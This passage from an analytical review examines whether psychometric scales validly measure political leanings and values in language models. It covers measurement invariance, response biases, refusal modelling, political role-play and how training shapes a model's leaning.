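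Several studies have given models Hofstede's survey, whose uncertainty avoidance index describes countries, not individuals. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) told seven models to answer for particular countries. On uncertainty avoidance, their answers differed most on whether to follow company policy or use one's own judgement. Models answering for Western countries tended to favour judgement, while those answering for Japan favoured strict obedience to the policy. These answers show what models have learned about countries or stereotypes of them, and they aren't always accurate. When told to answer for France, all seven models came out closer to the United States than to France across Hofstede's dimensions.

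Some versions of the survey don't ask for the model's own view. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) includes a question about how proud "the average person" is to be a citizen of their country, which a model can answer correctly without valuing national pride. Comparing a model's result with the published national scores is also invalid, because according to the survey's manual, cited in *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), scores are comparable only between samples matched on everything except nationality.

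A hedged writing style is not reliable evidence that a model tolerates ambiguity. Chat assistants often set out both sides, add conditions and avoid a firm conclusion, but hedged prose can also express a strong wish for certainty. Suppose a user asks whether to accept a job before the contract is ready. One reply might list several considerations on each side and then advise her to wait until every detail is in writing. Another might say bluntly that nobody can know how the job will turn out and that she should take it. The second reply shows more comfort with uncertainty, even though it is less hedged.

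Refusals are also poor evidence of how a model handles an open question, since it may decline a question about abortion because its developers want it to stay out of politics. Leaving refusals out can still distort a result if models skip some kinds of item more than others. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave nine models seven scales, including ones for social dominance and thinking style, and for this reason kept unanswered items as a separate category.

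A more direct test would keep the possible harm the same and change only how much is unknown. For example, researchers could ask a model to advise a farmer choosing between two seeds. One is known to fail in half of all years. The other has no track record, and nothing suggests that it is better or worse. If the model consistently recommended the first seed, even when that seed paid slightly less, that would be evidence that the model avoids ambiguity, however confident or hesitant its advice sounded.

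## Whether psychological scales measure the same trait in a model

A model's low authoritarianism score is evidence of a left-wing value profile only if the scale measures roughly the same thing in a model as in a person. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers usually assume this without testing it. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

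### Four checks on a scale

Psychologists check several properties of a scale before they trust its scores:

- Reliability is consistency. If a man scores high on need for order on Monday and low on Tuesday, and nothing in his life has changed, the test is unreliable.
- Factor structure is the pattern of which answers rise and fall together. For example, people who want children to obey also tend to want traditions respected, so the two items may reflect one underlying trait, or factor.
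- Measurement invariance means that people with the same level of a trait give the same answers, whatever group they belong to. An item about obeying the Church fails this check if a Pole agrees with it more than an equally deferential Dane does, simply because more Poles are religious.
- Criterion validity means that scores predict something outside the test. A driving theory test has it if people with high marks go on to have fewer accidents.

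Sühr and colleagues describe the link between a trait and an answer with a simple equation:

answer = α + λ × trait + error

Here α is the expected answer from someone at the zero point of the trait, and λ, the loading, is how much the expected answer rises with each unit of the trait. Suppose that for people, an item about keeping some groups in their place has an α of 3 and a λ of 0.8. Someone one unit above zero in preference for hierarchy would answer 3.8 on average, and someone one unit below would answer 2.2. If a model always rejects the item, as post-training may have taught it to, λ is zero for that model and the item can't be used to measure its preference for hierarchy.

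Invariance requires α and λ to be the same for models as for people. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, using a questionnaire designed to separate five personality traits. They collected 100 completed questionnaires from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in each of several set-ups, mostly with the model playing invented people. None of the models' answers formed the five separate clusters found in people's answers. All three models are now old, but later work on authoritarianism has found similar problems.

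### Authoritarianism scales and realistic writing

Einwiller and colleagues ran several of these checks on AuAu, their benchmark of 15 authoritarianism scales. They measured reliability partly with Cronbach's alpha, which rises when the items on a scale correlate with one another. Some scales reached the minimum of 0.7 that researchers usually want, but others fell well short, including the very short scale by Bizumic and Duckitt and one that measures submission, aggression and conventionalism separately.

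The short scale's low alpha is less damaging than it looks, because alpha also depends on the number of items. If items correlate at 0.2 on average, a 30-item scale has an alpha of 0.88, while a six-item scale has an alpha of only 0.60. Six items covering three parts of authoritarianism would probably have a low alpha in people too.

The models' answers also fitted the human factor structures poorly. Free answers fitted better than fixed-option ones and came close to an acceptable fit on a few scales. But factor analysis normally needs hundreds of independent respondents, so 17 models are too few to show much about structure either way.

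Einwiller and colleagues tested criterion validity by correlating each model's rate of authoritarian answers on the more artificial tests with its rate on realistic writing tasks.

| Test | Correlation with realistic tasks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed options | 0.01 | −0.47 to 0.61 |
| Free answers | 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.91 |
| Scenarios | 0.56 | −0.05 to 0.86 |

The intervals are wide because the calculation used only 14 models. The fixed-option result is compatible with anything from a moderate relation in the wrong direction to a fairly strong one in the right direction. The free-answer result is compatible with anything from almost no relation to a nearly perfect one. The free-answer result may also depend heavily on Grok, GigaChat and EuroLLM, whose rates were well above those of the other 11 models.

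The researchers combined the three tests to predict the realistic rate of a model they had left out, and their predictions were typically off by 1.3 percentage points. The actual rates ranged only from about 1 to 7.7 per cent, so an error that large could easily lead someone to confuse an average model with a worrying one. Free answers are still the more promising format, probably because writing about a statement is closer to ordinary use than choosing a number.

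### Sexism, racism and moral foundations

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral foundations, and paired each with a practical task. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women. For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users moving to the same city. For moral foundations, they advised on dilemmas. In one, Julia's boss has deliberately not told some colleagues about an event, and Julia wonders whether to tell them. The researchers counted advice to keep quiet as support for authority.

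Rewording the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed the answers of 144 Americans who took both versions. Reversing the order of the answer options changed the models' answers much more, although it hardly affects people. On the moral foundations questionnaire, the models gave the same answer in both orders only 58 per cent of the time on average, and no model exceeded 72 per cent. This measure is strict, since it counts a move of one step on a six-point scale as a change. But liberals and conservatives often differ by only about one step on a foundation, so order effects could distort a model's profile.

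Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models with higher racism scores tended to have higher sexism scores (correlation 0.47), and those that scored higher on valuing authority tended to score higher on protective, old-fashioned attitudes to women (0.43). However, the scores did not predict behaviour. Their correlations with the practical tasks were negative for sexism and racism, and at best weakly positive for the moral foundations.

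The practical tasks also have faults. One measure of sexism in the letters is whether those about women contain more "communal" words, but the printed list of such words includes "her" and "him" and not "his". "Her work" in a letter about Kelly therefore adds a communal word, while "his work" in a letter about Joseph does not, so letters about women look more communal even if they are otherwise identical. In the dilemmas, advising a man to keep his dog after it has bitten a child counts as the less caring choice, though many people would say putting the dog down is less caring.

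Faults like these add noise, which pulls a correlation towards zero but is unlikely to make it negative. The housing task is less prone to them because its paired prompts differ in a single word. Larger models tended to score lower for racism on the questionnaire, yet showed a larger gap between the neighbourhoods they recommended to white and Black users. Larger models may have more information about who lives where, in which case the gap reflects that information as well as attitude. Even so, a low questionnaire score doesn't indicate that the gap is small.

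Questionnaire results can therefore agree with one another without predicting behaviour. If a model's left-wing positions and its low authoritarianism score both come from questionnaires, they are only weak evidence that the two match.

These failures might only mean that questions written for humans are the wrong ones for models. Sühr and colleagues recommend developing tests specifically for AI. Contreras (2026) did this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The answers formed five factors, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. For most developers, leaving out that developer's models changed the factors little.

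People then rated samples of the models' ordinary replies. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and these ratings was 0.09. Wordiness was the only partial exception, at 0.40. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but raters found it far more guarded. Writing better items doesn't solve the problem if models' self-descriptions have little to do with their behaviour.

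Contreras also found that self-descriptions of helpfulness and adaptability correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. This casts some doubt on AuAu's best result, because AI judges, including versions of Google's Gemma 4, scored both the free answers and the realistic writing. Some of the 0.65 could come from how these judges score text.

### Yes-saying, good impressions and familiar items

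Researchers can measure yes-saying, or agreeing with everything, by comparing answers to opposite items. Suppose a model gives 4 out of 5 to both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". Reversing the second answer turns it into a 2, so the two scores for extraversion differ by 2 points. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues calculated this difference across a 50-item personality test. The average was about zero for roughly a million people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

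Models can also be biased towards disagreeing. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) asked five models about legal texts in several ways, such as "valid or void?", "do you agree that this is valid?" and "do you disagree that this is valid?" Out of 3,394 answers, GPT-4o chose the first option, such as "valid", 2,129 times when the question was neutral, 1,417 times when asked whether it agreed with that option, and 1,476 times when asked whether it disagreed. The other four models also chose the first option less often in both the "agree" and "disagree" versions. This looks like a tendency to reject whatever claim the question contains, which fits the counts better than Braun's conclusion that in English the models favour the word "no", whatever it means.

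If that tendency extends to rating scales, the models' low F-scale scores would be partly an effect of the format, because the scale has no reversed items. Balanced scales such as Bizumic and Duckitt's protect against both biases, but they give a respondent who always picks the same answer a middling score, which looks like moderation.

Models may also give the answer that makes the best impression. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models play 50 invented people with known personalities, first answering honestly and then trying to look good. When the models rated how much they agreed with each statement, trying to look good significantly shifted all 45 scores (five traits for each of nine models). The researchers then paired equally flattering statements and asked which one described the person better. Only four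 of the 45 scores still shifted significantly, although the paired test was somewhat worse at recovering the personalities.

The experiment shows that models can present themselves favourably on request, but not how much they do so unprompted. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites evidence that models avoid endorsing hedonism when asked directly but reveal it in indirect prompts, so direct questions may well miss some values. A political version of the paired test could ask a model to choose between "I respect my elders" and "I treat strangers as equals". Both sound admirable, so a tendency to give favourable answers would not determine the choice.

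Many of the questionnaires were probably also in the models' training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the moral foundations questionnaire and a Schwartz values survey. The models scored 0.94 out of 1 on average at naming the trait behind an item. When told to aim for a particular score on each item, GPT-5 missed by 0.1 points on average, while random answers would miss by about 2.

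A model can name the trait an item measures without having memorized the item, since an item about teaching children respect for authority is plainly about authority. When models tried to reproduce items from their number in the questionnaire, their versions were on average no closer to the originals than a plain definition of the trait would be. GPT-5 did much better, and it also filled in a missing key word correctly 79 per cent of the time. For most models, understanding what an item measures and what a liberal would answer is a bigger danger than memorization, because models can still use that understanding when the items are rewritten.

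### Separating refusal from leaning

A model may also decline to take a position, a problem that Wachter and colleagues address. Suppose one model answers 10 of 100 questions, giving eight left-wing answers and two right-wing ones, and another answers all 100, with 80 on the left and 20 on the right. Counting refusals as neutral makes the first model look almost centrist. Leaving them out makes the two models look the same, even though the first rarely gives an opinion.

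Their solution uses item response theory, which estimates a respondent's position and the properties of each question together. The first stage models refusal. In its standard form, the probability of refusing a question is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's general tendency to refuse, b is how high that tendency must be before refusal becomes more likely than not, and a is how sharply the question separates models that refuse a lot from those that don't. Take a model with a θ of 1 and two questions with an a of 1. It would refuse a touchy question with a b of 0 about 73 per cent of the time, and a milder one with a b of 2 about 27 per cent of the time. The second stage takes only the questions that the model answered and estimates a separate left-right score.

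Wachter and colleagues applied this to 105 statements and six models. Two were the ordinary versions of ChatGPT 3.5 and the small Llama 3.2 1B, and the researchers trained a left-wing and a right-wing version of each. The ordinary ChatGPT avoided taking a position 92.55 per cent of the time and the ordinary Llama 55.02 per cent, while the partisan versions did this much less often. On the statements they answered, each ordinary model scored between its left-wing and right-wing versions.

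The researchers conclude that ordinary models are less ideological than other studies suggest, but ChatGPT's left-right score is based on only about eight answered statements per run. The ordinary models also scored between two deliberately partisan models, and a model in that range could still be well to the left of voters. Because the 630 sets of answers came from just six models, the estimates for each question look more certain than they are.

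Refusal also varies considerably between newer models. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found first-time refusal rates below 1 per cent in most models with downloadable weights, but higher rates in all three closed models. Separating refusal from political leaning is therefore most useful when comparing models that differ in how often they refuse.

### Correlations across people

Better items and scoring would still leave a more basic objection, which can be set out in four premises:

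1. The psychological profile of the left is a set of correlations across many people.
2. Such correlations support predictions about a new respondent only if that respondent belongs to the population they came from.
3. A model does not belong to the human population, and one model is not a population of its own.
4. A set of models is not a sample of independent individuals, because models share training data and methods.

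If these are right, human research gives no reason to expect a left-leaning model to be low in authoritarianism, and it would be hard to find such a reason by studying a collection of today's models.

The first premise accurately describes how psychologists built the profile. The second is also sound. Hofstede's index, for example, describes countries but not the people in them. A link between politics and authority that holds across Britons may not hold across chatbots.

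Researchers have tried to get around the third premise by treating one model as many people. Running the model a thousand times mostly measures how random its answers are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) explains that when researchers compare models by averaging 20 runs of each, each model counts as one case. Giving the model a different role each time produces more variety, but the results then depend on the roles. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models playing survey respondents, the models treated each role as a single direction and applied it even to traits that are separate in people. A population made this way would show tidy links between politics and values because the model associates them.

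The fourth premise is partly true. Sühr and colleagues point out that many of the roughly 4,500 models on a public leaderboard were built on a few originals. Jung and colleagues left out factor analysis because nobody has established what a proper sample of models would be. But models share training to different degrees, and statistical methods can account for related cases, as they do for pupils in the same school.

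The objection means that correlations found in humans don't justify inferring a model's values from its political positions. A researcher can still report that a model's answers on authority resemble those of an average Labour voter, as long as nobody takes the resemblance as evidence of what the model will do in other situations.

### What a fair comparison would need

The best reply to the objection is to look for correlations among models instead of relying on the human ones. This requires models to differ in stable ways, and some evidence suggests they do. *Machine individuality* (2026) analyses 74.9 million ratings of words by ten models. On average, 16.9 per cent of the variation came from a model's particular reactions to particular words, after separating out its general rating habits and random noise. Word ratings have little to do with politics, but they show that models can differ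 in more than their biases in using a scale.

A study of political values would need many more than ten models. By the usual formula, it would need about 47 independent respondents for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.40, the British figure for authoritarianism and conservatism, and about 114 for a correlation of 0.26, the figure for need for order and closure. Contreras's 25 models came from only 17 developers, so even a large collection of models may contain few independent cases. The analysis should group related models together and check that the result holds when any one developer is left out.

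The sample would also need models with varied politics. If nearly every model is on the left, there is little political variation for authoritarianism to correlate with. Scores that bunch at the bottom of a scale, as the social dominance scores did, cause the same problem. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) checks for both before interpreting correlations between self-reports and behaviour.

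Researchers should use the same wordings and apparent askers for political and value questions, and reverse the order of the options half the time. New items, presented in equally flattering pairs, would reduce the effects of memory and self-presentation. At least one measure of values should come from behaviour, such as the advice a model gives an employee with an unreasonable boss, and people should rate some of that behaviour. A correlation found this way would describe language models and might differ from the correlation in humans.

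Researchers can work around the shortage of independent models by comparing one model's scores under different prompts. *MindShift* (2025) did this with a clinical personality test, adding a bias to the prompt and checking whether the scores moved as expected. In large models they did at least 95 per cent of the time, which the paper presents as evidence that the test is valid. But any model that understands the items could follow such an instruction, just as GPT-5 could produce a target score.

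A stronger test would check for Converse's dynamic constraint by training the model towards a new position on taxation, for example, and seeing whether its advice about authority also changes. Sühr and colleagues consider the ability to intervene like this an advantage of studying models rather than people. But the result could not confirm the human profile, because two things can be related one way within a respondent and the opposite way across respondents. Fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones, for instance, but a typist makes more mistakes when she hurries.

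## What models do when asked to be liberal or conservative

A model can reproduce the values typical of liberals or conservatives without having those values itself, just as a lifelong liberal who follows politics could fill in a questionnaire much as a conservative would. Some researchers have tested this ability by giving a model a political label and measuring the values it expresses, and others by giving it a value and measuring the political views it expresses.

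### Playing a liberal or a conservative

In an early test, reported in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the moral foundations questionnaire to DaVinci2, a version of GPT-3 older than ChatGPT. The model answered it once with no role and again after a sentence such as "You are politically conservative." For each of the five foundations, the researchers took the difference between the model's score and a human group's average, then added up the differences. Each foundation is scored from 0 to 5, so a total of 1.23 means an average difference of about a quarter of a point per foundation.

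Telling the model that it was conservative doubled its distance from conservatives in an online sample, to 2.44, compared with when it had no role. Its distance from conservative students also grew, from 2.57 to 2.90 in the United States and from 2.57 to 2.97 in South Korea. The liberal instruction worked as intended and cut the model's distance from online liberals from 4.03 to 2.53.

The "conservative" model put less weight on fairness, which real conservatives rate highly. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the model learned "a sort of caricature" of conservatism from its training text. But in the online sample, its conservative role was no less accurate than its liberal one (2.44 against 2.53). The conservative instruction appears to reduce accuracy mainly because the model's default answers were already so close to conservatives' answers. Among the Korean students, however, the conservative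 role was much less accurate than the liberal one.

The same researchers then had the model talk to a fundraiser for Save the Children. It gave an average of $93 with no role, $96 as a liberal and only $24 as a conservative, because it usually refused to donate in that role. Yet Abdulhai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which American conservatives gave more to charity than liberals did. Prompts chosen to raise the model's score on a single moral foundation didn't reduce donations in this way. It gave $98 after "You believe in traditional roles", the prompt that raised its authority score most, and $145 after "You would sacrifice yourself for your country", the prompt that raised its loyalty score most. The low donations therefore seem to come from the label "conservative" and whatever stereotypes the model had learned about it, rather than from the values that the questionnaire links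 to conservatives.

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues repeated the role-play with their four newer models. The liberal role lowered the models' authority scores by 1.59 points and their purity scores by 1.67, while the conservative role barely changed the default answers. Across the five foundations, the models' scores differed from real liberals' averages by 0.16 points in the liberal role and from real conservatives' averages by 0.63 points in the conservative role.

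Most of that difference comes from a tendency to agree with everything. The role-played conservatives scored higher than real ones on all five foundations. This tendency has less effect on how far care and fairness score above the other three foundations. That gap was 0.18 points wider for role-played liberals than for real ones, and 0.14 points wider for role-played conservatives. By this measure the two roles were about equally accurate, and the role-played conservatives were, if anything, slightly too liberal.

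Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, also found that models matched conservatives less closely than liberals. He told open models that they were "politically and ethically" liberal, moderate or conservative and had each one answer the questionnaire 50 times. The average squared error was 0.67 for liberals and 0.97 for conservatives, or typical errors of about 0.8 and 1.0 points. Larger models were not consistently more accurate. Answers varied most in the moderate role, perhaps because "moderate" describes so many combinations of views.

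These three studies are less independent than they look, because they all rely on human averages that Graham, Haidt and their colleagues published in 2009 and 2011, with some Korean data from 2012. If the conservatives in those samples were unusual, all three studies would make models look bad at portraying conservatives.

### How much models exaggerate

A role-played conservative can be wrong by being too conservative or not conservative enough. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measured this error using ten policy questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey in which people place themselves on a scale, usually from 1 to 7, and also say where they think each party stands. The researchers asked six models to place the parties too. Because the models were describing partisans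 rather than playing them, this mostly tests their knowledge.

Their measure of exaggeration, γ (gamma), comes from an equation that can be written as

predicted position = own average + γ × (own average − other side's average)

The two averages are calculated from where each party's supporters place themselves. A γ of 0 means the prediction is exactly right, and a γ of 1 means it overshoots by the full real difference between the parties. A negative γ means the prediction makes the party look closer to its opponents than it is.

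On a health insurance scale from 1 (government plan) to 7 (private insurance), Republicans placed themselves at 4.9 on average and Democrats at 3.1. GPT-3.5 placed the Republican Party at 6.9. Its prediction was 2.0 points too high and the real difference between the parties was 1.8, so γ is 2.0 ÷ 1.8, or 1.11. Survey respondents placed the Republican Party at 5.13, which gives a γ of 0.13.

The published γ values describe the Republican side. Averaged over the ten questions, γ was 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, 0.89 for GPT-4, and between 0.59 and 0.86 for the other three models. For people it was 0.44, mostly because of one question about women's role in society. Republicans and Democrats differed by only 0.27 points on that question, so a modest overshoot produced a γ of 3.26. Without it, the human average falls to about 0.13, while GPT-3.5's stays above 1.5.

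Jeoung and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to a habit psychologists have found in people, who tend to judge a group by what sets it apart rather than by what is common in it. For example, people picture the Irish with red hair because it is much rarer elsewhere, although only about 10 per cent of Irish people have it. On defence spending, the most common Republican answer was 4, the middle of the scale, but the answer that most distinguished Republicans from Democrats was 6. GPT-3.5 placed the party at 6.7, two points above the average Republican answer.

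Some of this apparent exaggeration may be accurate. The models had to place "the Republican Party", whose politicians may well be further right than its voters. The survey file also covers several decades, during which the parties moved apart, whereas a model asked about "Republicans" probably describes recent ones. The human guesses come from those same decades, so comparing the models with them doesn't fully remove this mismatch.

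The models exaggerated less when predicting values than when predicting policy positions. For Republicans' answers to the moral foundations questionnaire, the six models' average γ was about 0.3, compared with 1.1 for the policy questions. The highest was 0.90, for Qwen 2.5 72B, and Llama 3 8B made Republicans look less distinctive than they are (−0.33). The study did not include human predictions for this questionnaire, but Graham, Nosek and Haidt had already found that people exaggerate moral differences between liberals and conservatives.

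The models also didn't consistently distort one party more than the other. Averaged over the policy questions, GPT-3.5 placed Republicans 1.45 points too far right and Democrats 0.89 points too far left, while GPT-4's error was larger for Democrats (1.46) than for Republicans (0.46). The evidence that models portray conservatives less accurately than liberals therefore comes mainly from raw scores on the moral foundations questionnaire, where yes-saying accounts for much of the difference. All of these results come from models released before 2026, and newer ones may mimic liberals and conservatives better.

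### Adding a life story

A one-word label doesn't specify what kind of conservative a model should portray, so more detail might help. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues wrote 14 short biographies of liberals and 14 of conservatives, using traits that Pew surveys associate with each group. One conservative was John Davidson, a 61-year-old hardware store owner in small-town Iowa, who has Protestant values and is losing business to online retailers. One liberal was Mai Chen, a 27-year-old agnostic who runs a technology company and mentors young women.

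The table shows how many points higher or lower the role-played characters scored than real people on the same political side.

| Foundation | Liberal, label only | Liberal, with biography | Conservative, label only | Conservative, with biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.22 | +0.29 | +0.80 | +0.56 |
| Fairness | +0.09 | −0.07 | +0.63 | +0.29 |
| Loyalty | +0.20 | −0.16 | +0.80 | +1.13 |
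| Authority | −0.29 | −0.54 | +0.44 | +1.38 |
| Purity | +0.03 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +1.38 |

The biographies made both characters more stereotypical. Without them, conservative characters had a gap between their care and fairness scores and their authority, purity and loyalty scores that was 0.14 points wider than in real conservatives. With them, the gap was 0.88 points narrower than in real conservatives, because care and fairness fell while authority, purity and loyalty rose. For liberal characters, the gap was already 0.18 points wider than in real liberals, and the biographies increased that difference to 0.40 points. A tendency to agree with statements can't explain these changes, because it would not raise some scores and lower others.

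It is less clear that the biographies made the models wrong about the people described. Each biography combines several traits typical of one side, and a real 61-year-old Protestant shopkeeper in rural Iowa may well respect authority more than the average conservative who fills in questionnaires on a research website. To find out, the researchers would need answers from real people who match the biographies.

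*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) used much longer life stories and didn't choose the traits in advance. The researchers had base models answer open questions from an oral history project, in the voice of whatever person the model made up. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or included irrelevant text such as computer code. The finished interviews averaged about 2,500 tokens. The researchers then asked each invented person about traits such as age, income and party, and used the answers to match the invented people to real survey respondents.

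They wanted models to answer as members of a party really do, instead of as outsiders imagine they do. They tested this with questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, such as whether the other side is immoral or would undermine democracy to win. The long interviews brought the answers up to 87 per cent closer to those of real people, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, which was used earlier to compare models with partisans. The length and consistency of the stories both contributed.

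Detailed life stories can therefore reduce the error if they describe individuals rather than list typical traits. But Kang and colleagues measured how partisans see each other, so it is still unclear whether the same method would correct a role-played conservative's scores on authority and purity.

### From values to political positions

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, did the reverse, assigning moral values to 12 models without mentioning politics and then giving them the Political Compass Test. Most were small open models, and the newest was GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

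To make a model endorse authority, the researchers showed it the six authority items from the moral foundations questionnaire, with answers already filled in. These included agreement that children need to learn respect for authority and that a soldier should obey orders he disagrees with. The prompt stated that these answers described the model's own moral outlook and asked for its opinion on one of the 62 political statements. To make the model reject authority, they reversed all six answers. The shift for a value is a pair of numbers:

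- economic shift = economic score when endorsing − economic score when rejecting
- social shift = social score when endorsing − social score when rejecting

Both axes run from −10 to 10, with higher scores further to the economic right or more socially authoritarian. When the models rejected authority, they averaged −4.06 on economics and −4.50 on social questions. When they endorsed it, they averaged −1.16 and 2.31, a shift of 2.90 to the economic right and about 6.80 towards social authoritarianism. Eleven of the 12 models moved in the authoritarian direction, and the other did not move on that axis. Half of the models crossed from the libertarian side to the authoritarian side.

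Endorsing care had the opposite effect. Models that rejected care averaged 0.96 on economics and −0.34 on social questions, close to the centre. Models that endorsed it averaged −4.80 and −4.00, which is 5.76 points further left and 3.67 points more libertarian.

These shifts measure the distance between two instructed positions, so they don't show how far each instruction moved a model from its default. The 26 models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested averaged −3.7 and −4.3 with no role, which is close to where these 12 ended up when they rejected authority or endorsed care. Most of the movement therefore probably came from the instructions to endorse authority and to reject care, which go against models' usual answers. This would fit a default character that is caring and not very deferential. The evidence is weak, though, because the two studies used different models, and a model that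 ignored its instructions would also have stayed near its default.

Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Schwartz's ten basic values. The table gives the average shifts for the moral foundations and for most of the basic values.

| Value | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 |
| Loyalty | 1.81 | 5.36 |
| Authority | 2.90 | 6.80 |
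| Purity | 0.61 | 4.83 |
| Universalism | −4.20 | −3.76 |
| Benevolence | −3.54 | −1.32 |
| Self-direction | 0.02 | −2.68 |
| Tradition | 0.71 | 3.91 |
| Conformity | 2.02 | 5.49 |
| Security | 0.91 | 4.89 |
| Power | 6.22 | 5.38 |
| Achievement | 5.23 | 4.18 |

The directions match the human profile well, but a single left-right scale doesn't capture the whole pattern. Tradition, security and purity moved the social score a great deal and the economic score hardly at all. Power and achievement moved the economic score furthest to the right. This resembles Duckitt's two paths, one through a wish for order and the other through a wish for power. The models' answers also allow for someone like the railwayman, since how highly he values tradition or security is a poor guide to his views on tax.

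### A causal link or knowledge of people

Yuan and colleagues present their experiment as a study of the causal relationship between moral values and political positions. It is causal in the sense that changing only the values described in the prompt changed the political answers. But a model that had merely learned which opinions go together in people would respond in the same way.

Two other versions of the prompt support this second explanation. In one, the six answers belonged to another person, and the model had to predict that person's political views regardless of its own. In the other, the model played a political strategist choosing positions that would appeal to a voter who had given those answers. For authority, the social shift was 6.80 when the answers were presented as the model's own, 7.53 when they were another person's and 9.28 when they were the voter's. The effect was at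 least as large when the model's own values played no part, so an ability to predict people's views is enough to explain the original result.

The effect of model size supports the same conclusion. Among four Qwen models of different sizes, the smallest changed its answers least and the second largest changed them most. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are better at playing a role.

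Some of the shift may come simply from the model avoiding contradictions with the answers in its prompt, which could move its score several points. One authority item states that men and women have different roles in society, and the Political Compass asks whether a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. The purity items praise chastity, and the quiz asks whether sex outside marriage is usually immoral. This overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the social shift rose to 9.12 when the researchers replaced the six items with one sentence stating that the model strongly endorsed or rejected authority. However, the word "authority" in that sentence is a strong hint about how to answer questions on obedience and discipline.

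The researchers also compared the models with 100 people from Britain and the United States, but only on two ethical theories. One was utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much they increase overall well-being. People who mostly accepted utilitarian choices in a set of dilemmas scored 0.77 points further right on economics and 1.86 points more authoritarian than people who mostly rejected them. The models shifted in the same directions, by 2.35 and 1.95 points, so their economic effect was about three times as large. Part of this difference is expected, because the models were given six answers that all pointed one way, while a person needed only a majority. The researchers made no similar comparison for authority or care, so it is unknown whether the models exaggerate how closely those values are tied to politics.

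Yuan and colleagues didn't vary the country in their prompts, and doing so would be a better test of learned knowledge. Acosta and Kemmelmeier report, for example, that closed-minded people in post-communist countries tend to favour left-wing economics. Researchers could describe two people who both value tradition and order, one from Ohio and one from Bulgaria. If a model predicted right-wing economic views for the first and left-wing ones for the second, it would be applying what it had learned about each population. If it predicted the same views for both, it would probably be applying the American pattern everywhere.

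Neither result would show whether the assistant's default positions depend on its own priorities. To test that, researchers would need to reverse the training test described earlier by changing the model's priorities without mentioning politics, then checking its default answers on policy.

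## How training produces the leaning

Psychologists explain people's ideology partly by motives, such as a wish for certainty or safety. A language model has no property or physical safety to protect, so its leaning must come from something else. The source could be its training text, its post-training, rewards for truthful answers, or the aims of the company that built it. These overlap, because the company chooses the text and carries out the post-training, but they lead to different predictions. If the text is responsible, base models should already lean left. If post-training is responsible, the leaning should appear or grow during that stage. Rewards for truthful answers should matter mainly on questions that facts can settle, and developers' aims should produce differences between companies' models.

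### The training text

In 2023 Shangbin Feng and colleagues traced models' political leanings to the text they learn from before post-training. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) report in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* that this work found models tend to take on the slant of their training text, with left-leaning text typically making them more liberal. This finding does not establish whether the huge mixture of text used to train a current assistant leans left.

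Neuman and colleagues think the training text leans left, because so much of it comes from urban, college-educated Western writers who emphasise individual rights and preventing harm. Park and colleagues, who had found a conservative profile in GPT-3.5, guessed instead that conservative material dominates the internet. Each group was explaining its own result, and neither measured the text.

### Before and after post-training

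*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared base models with their tuned versions, using seven pairs from seven companies, but it tested attitudes to countries rather than left and right. Each scenario described a clash between two countries, such as one shooting down a military plane that had entered its airspace. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. A model with a real preference should name a different country each time, so the main analysis used only the 31 of 79 scenarios where the models usually did.

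Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Tuning changed Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 the most. The base version's odds of favouring China were about 0.9 to 1, which isn't significantly different from even, and the tuned version's were about 18 to 1. Both versions had learned from the same, mainly Chinese text, so the text alone can't explain the preference.

A base model that appears neutral may still contain strong views. It predicts what would come next in a text, and if some writers would blame China and others would blame the United States, their answers can cancel out. Post-training would then select one kind of writer from those in the training text, which fits Marks and colleagues' comparison of the assistant to an author's character. Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have leanings that their test format doesn't bring out. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers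 a combined probability of only 0.04 per cent, so its result is very weak evidence that it is neutral.

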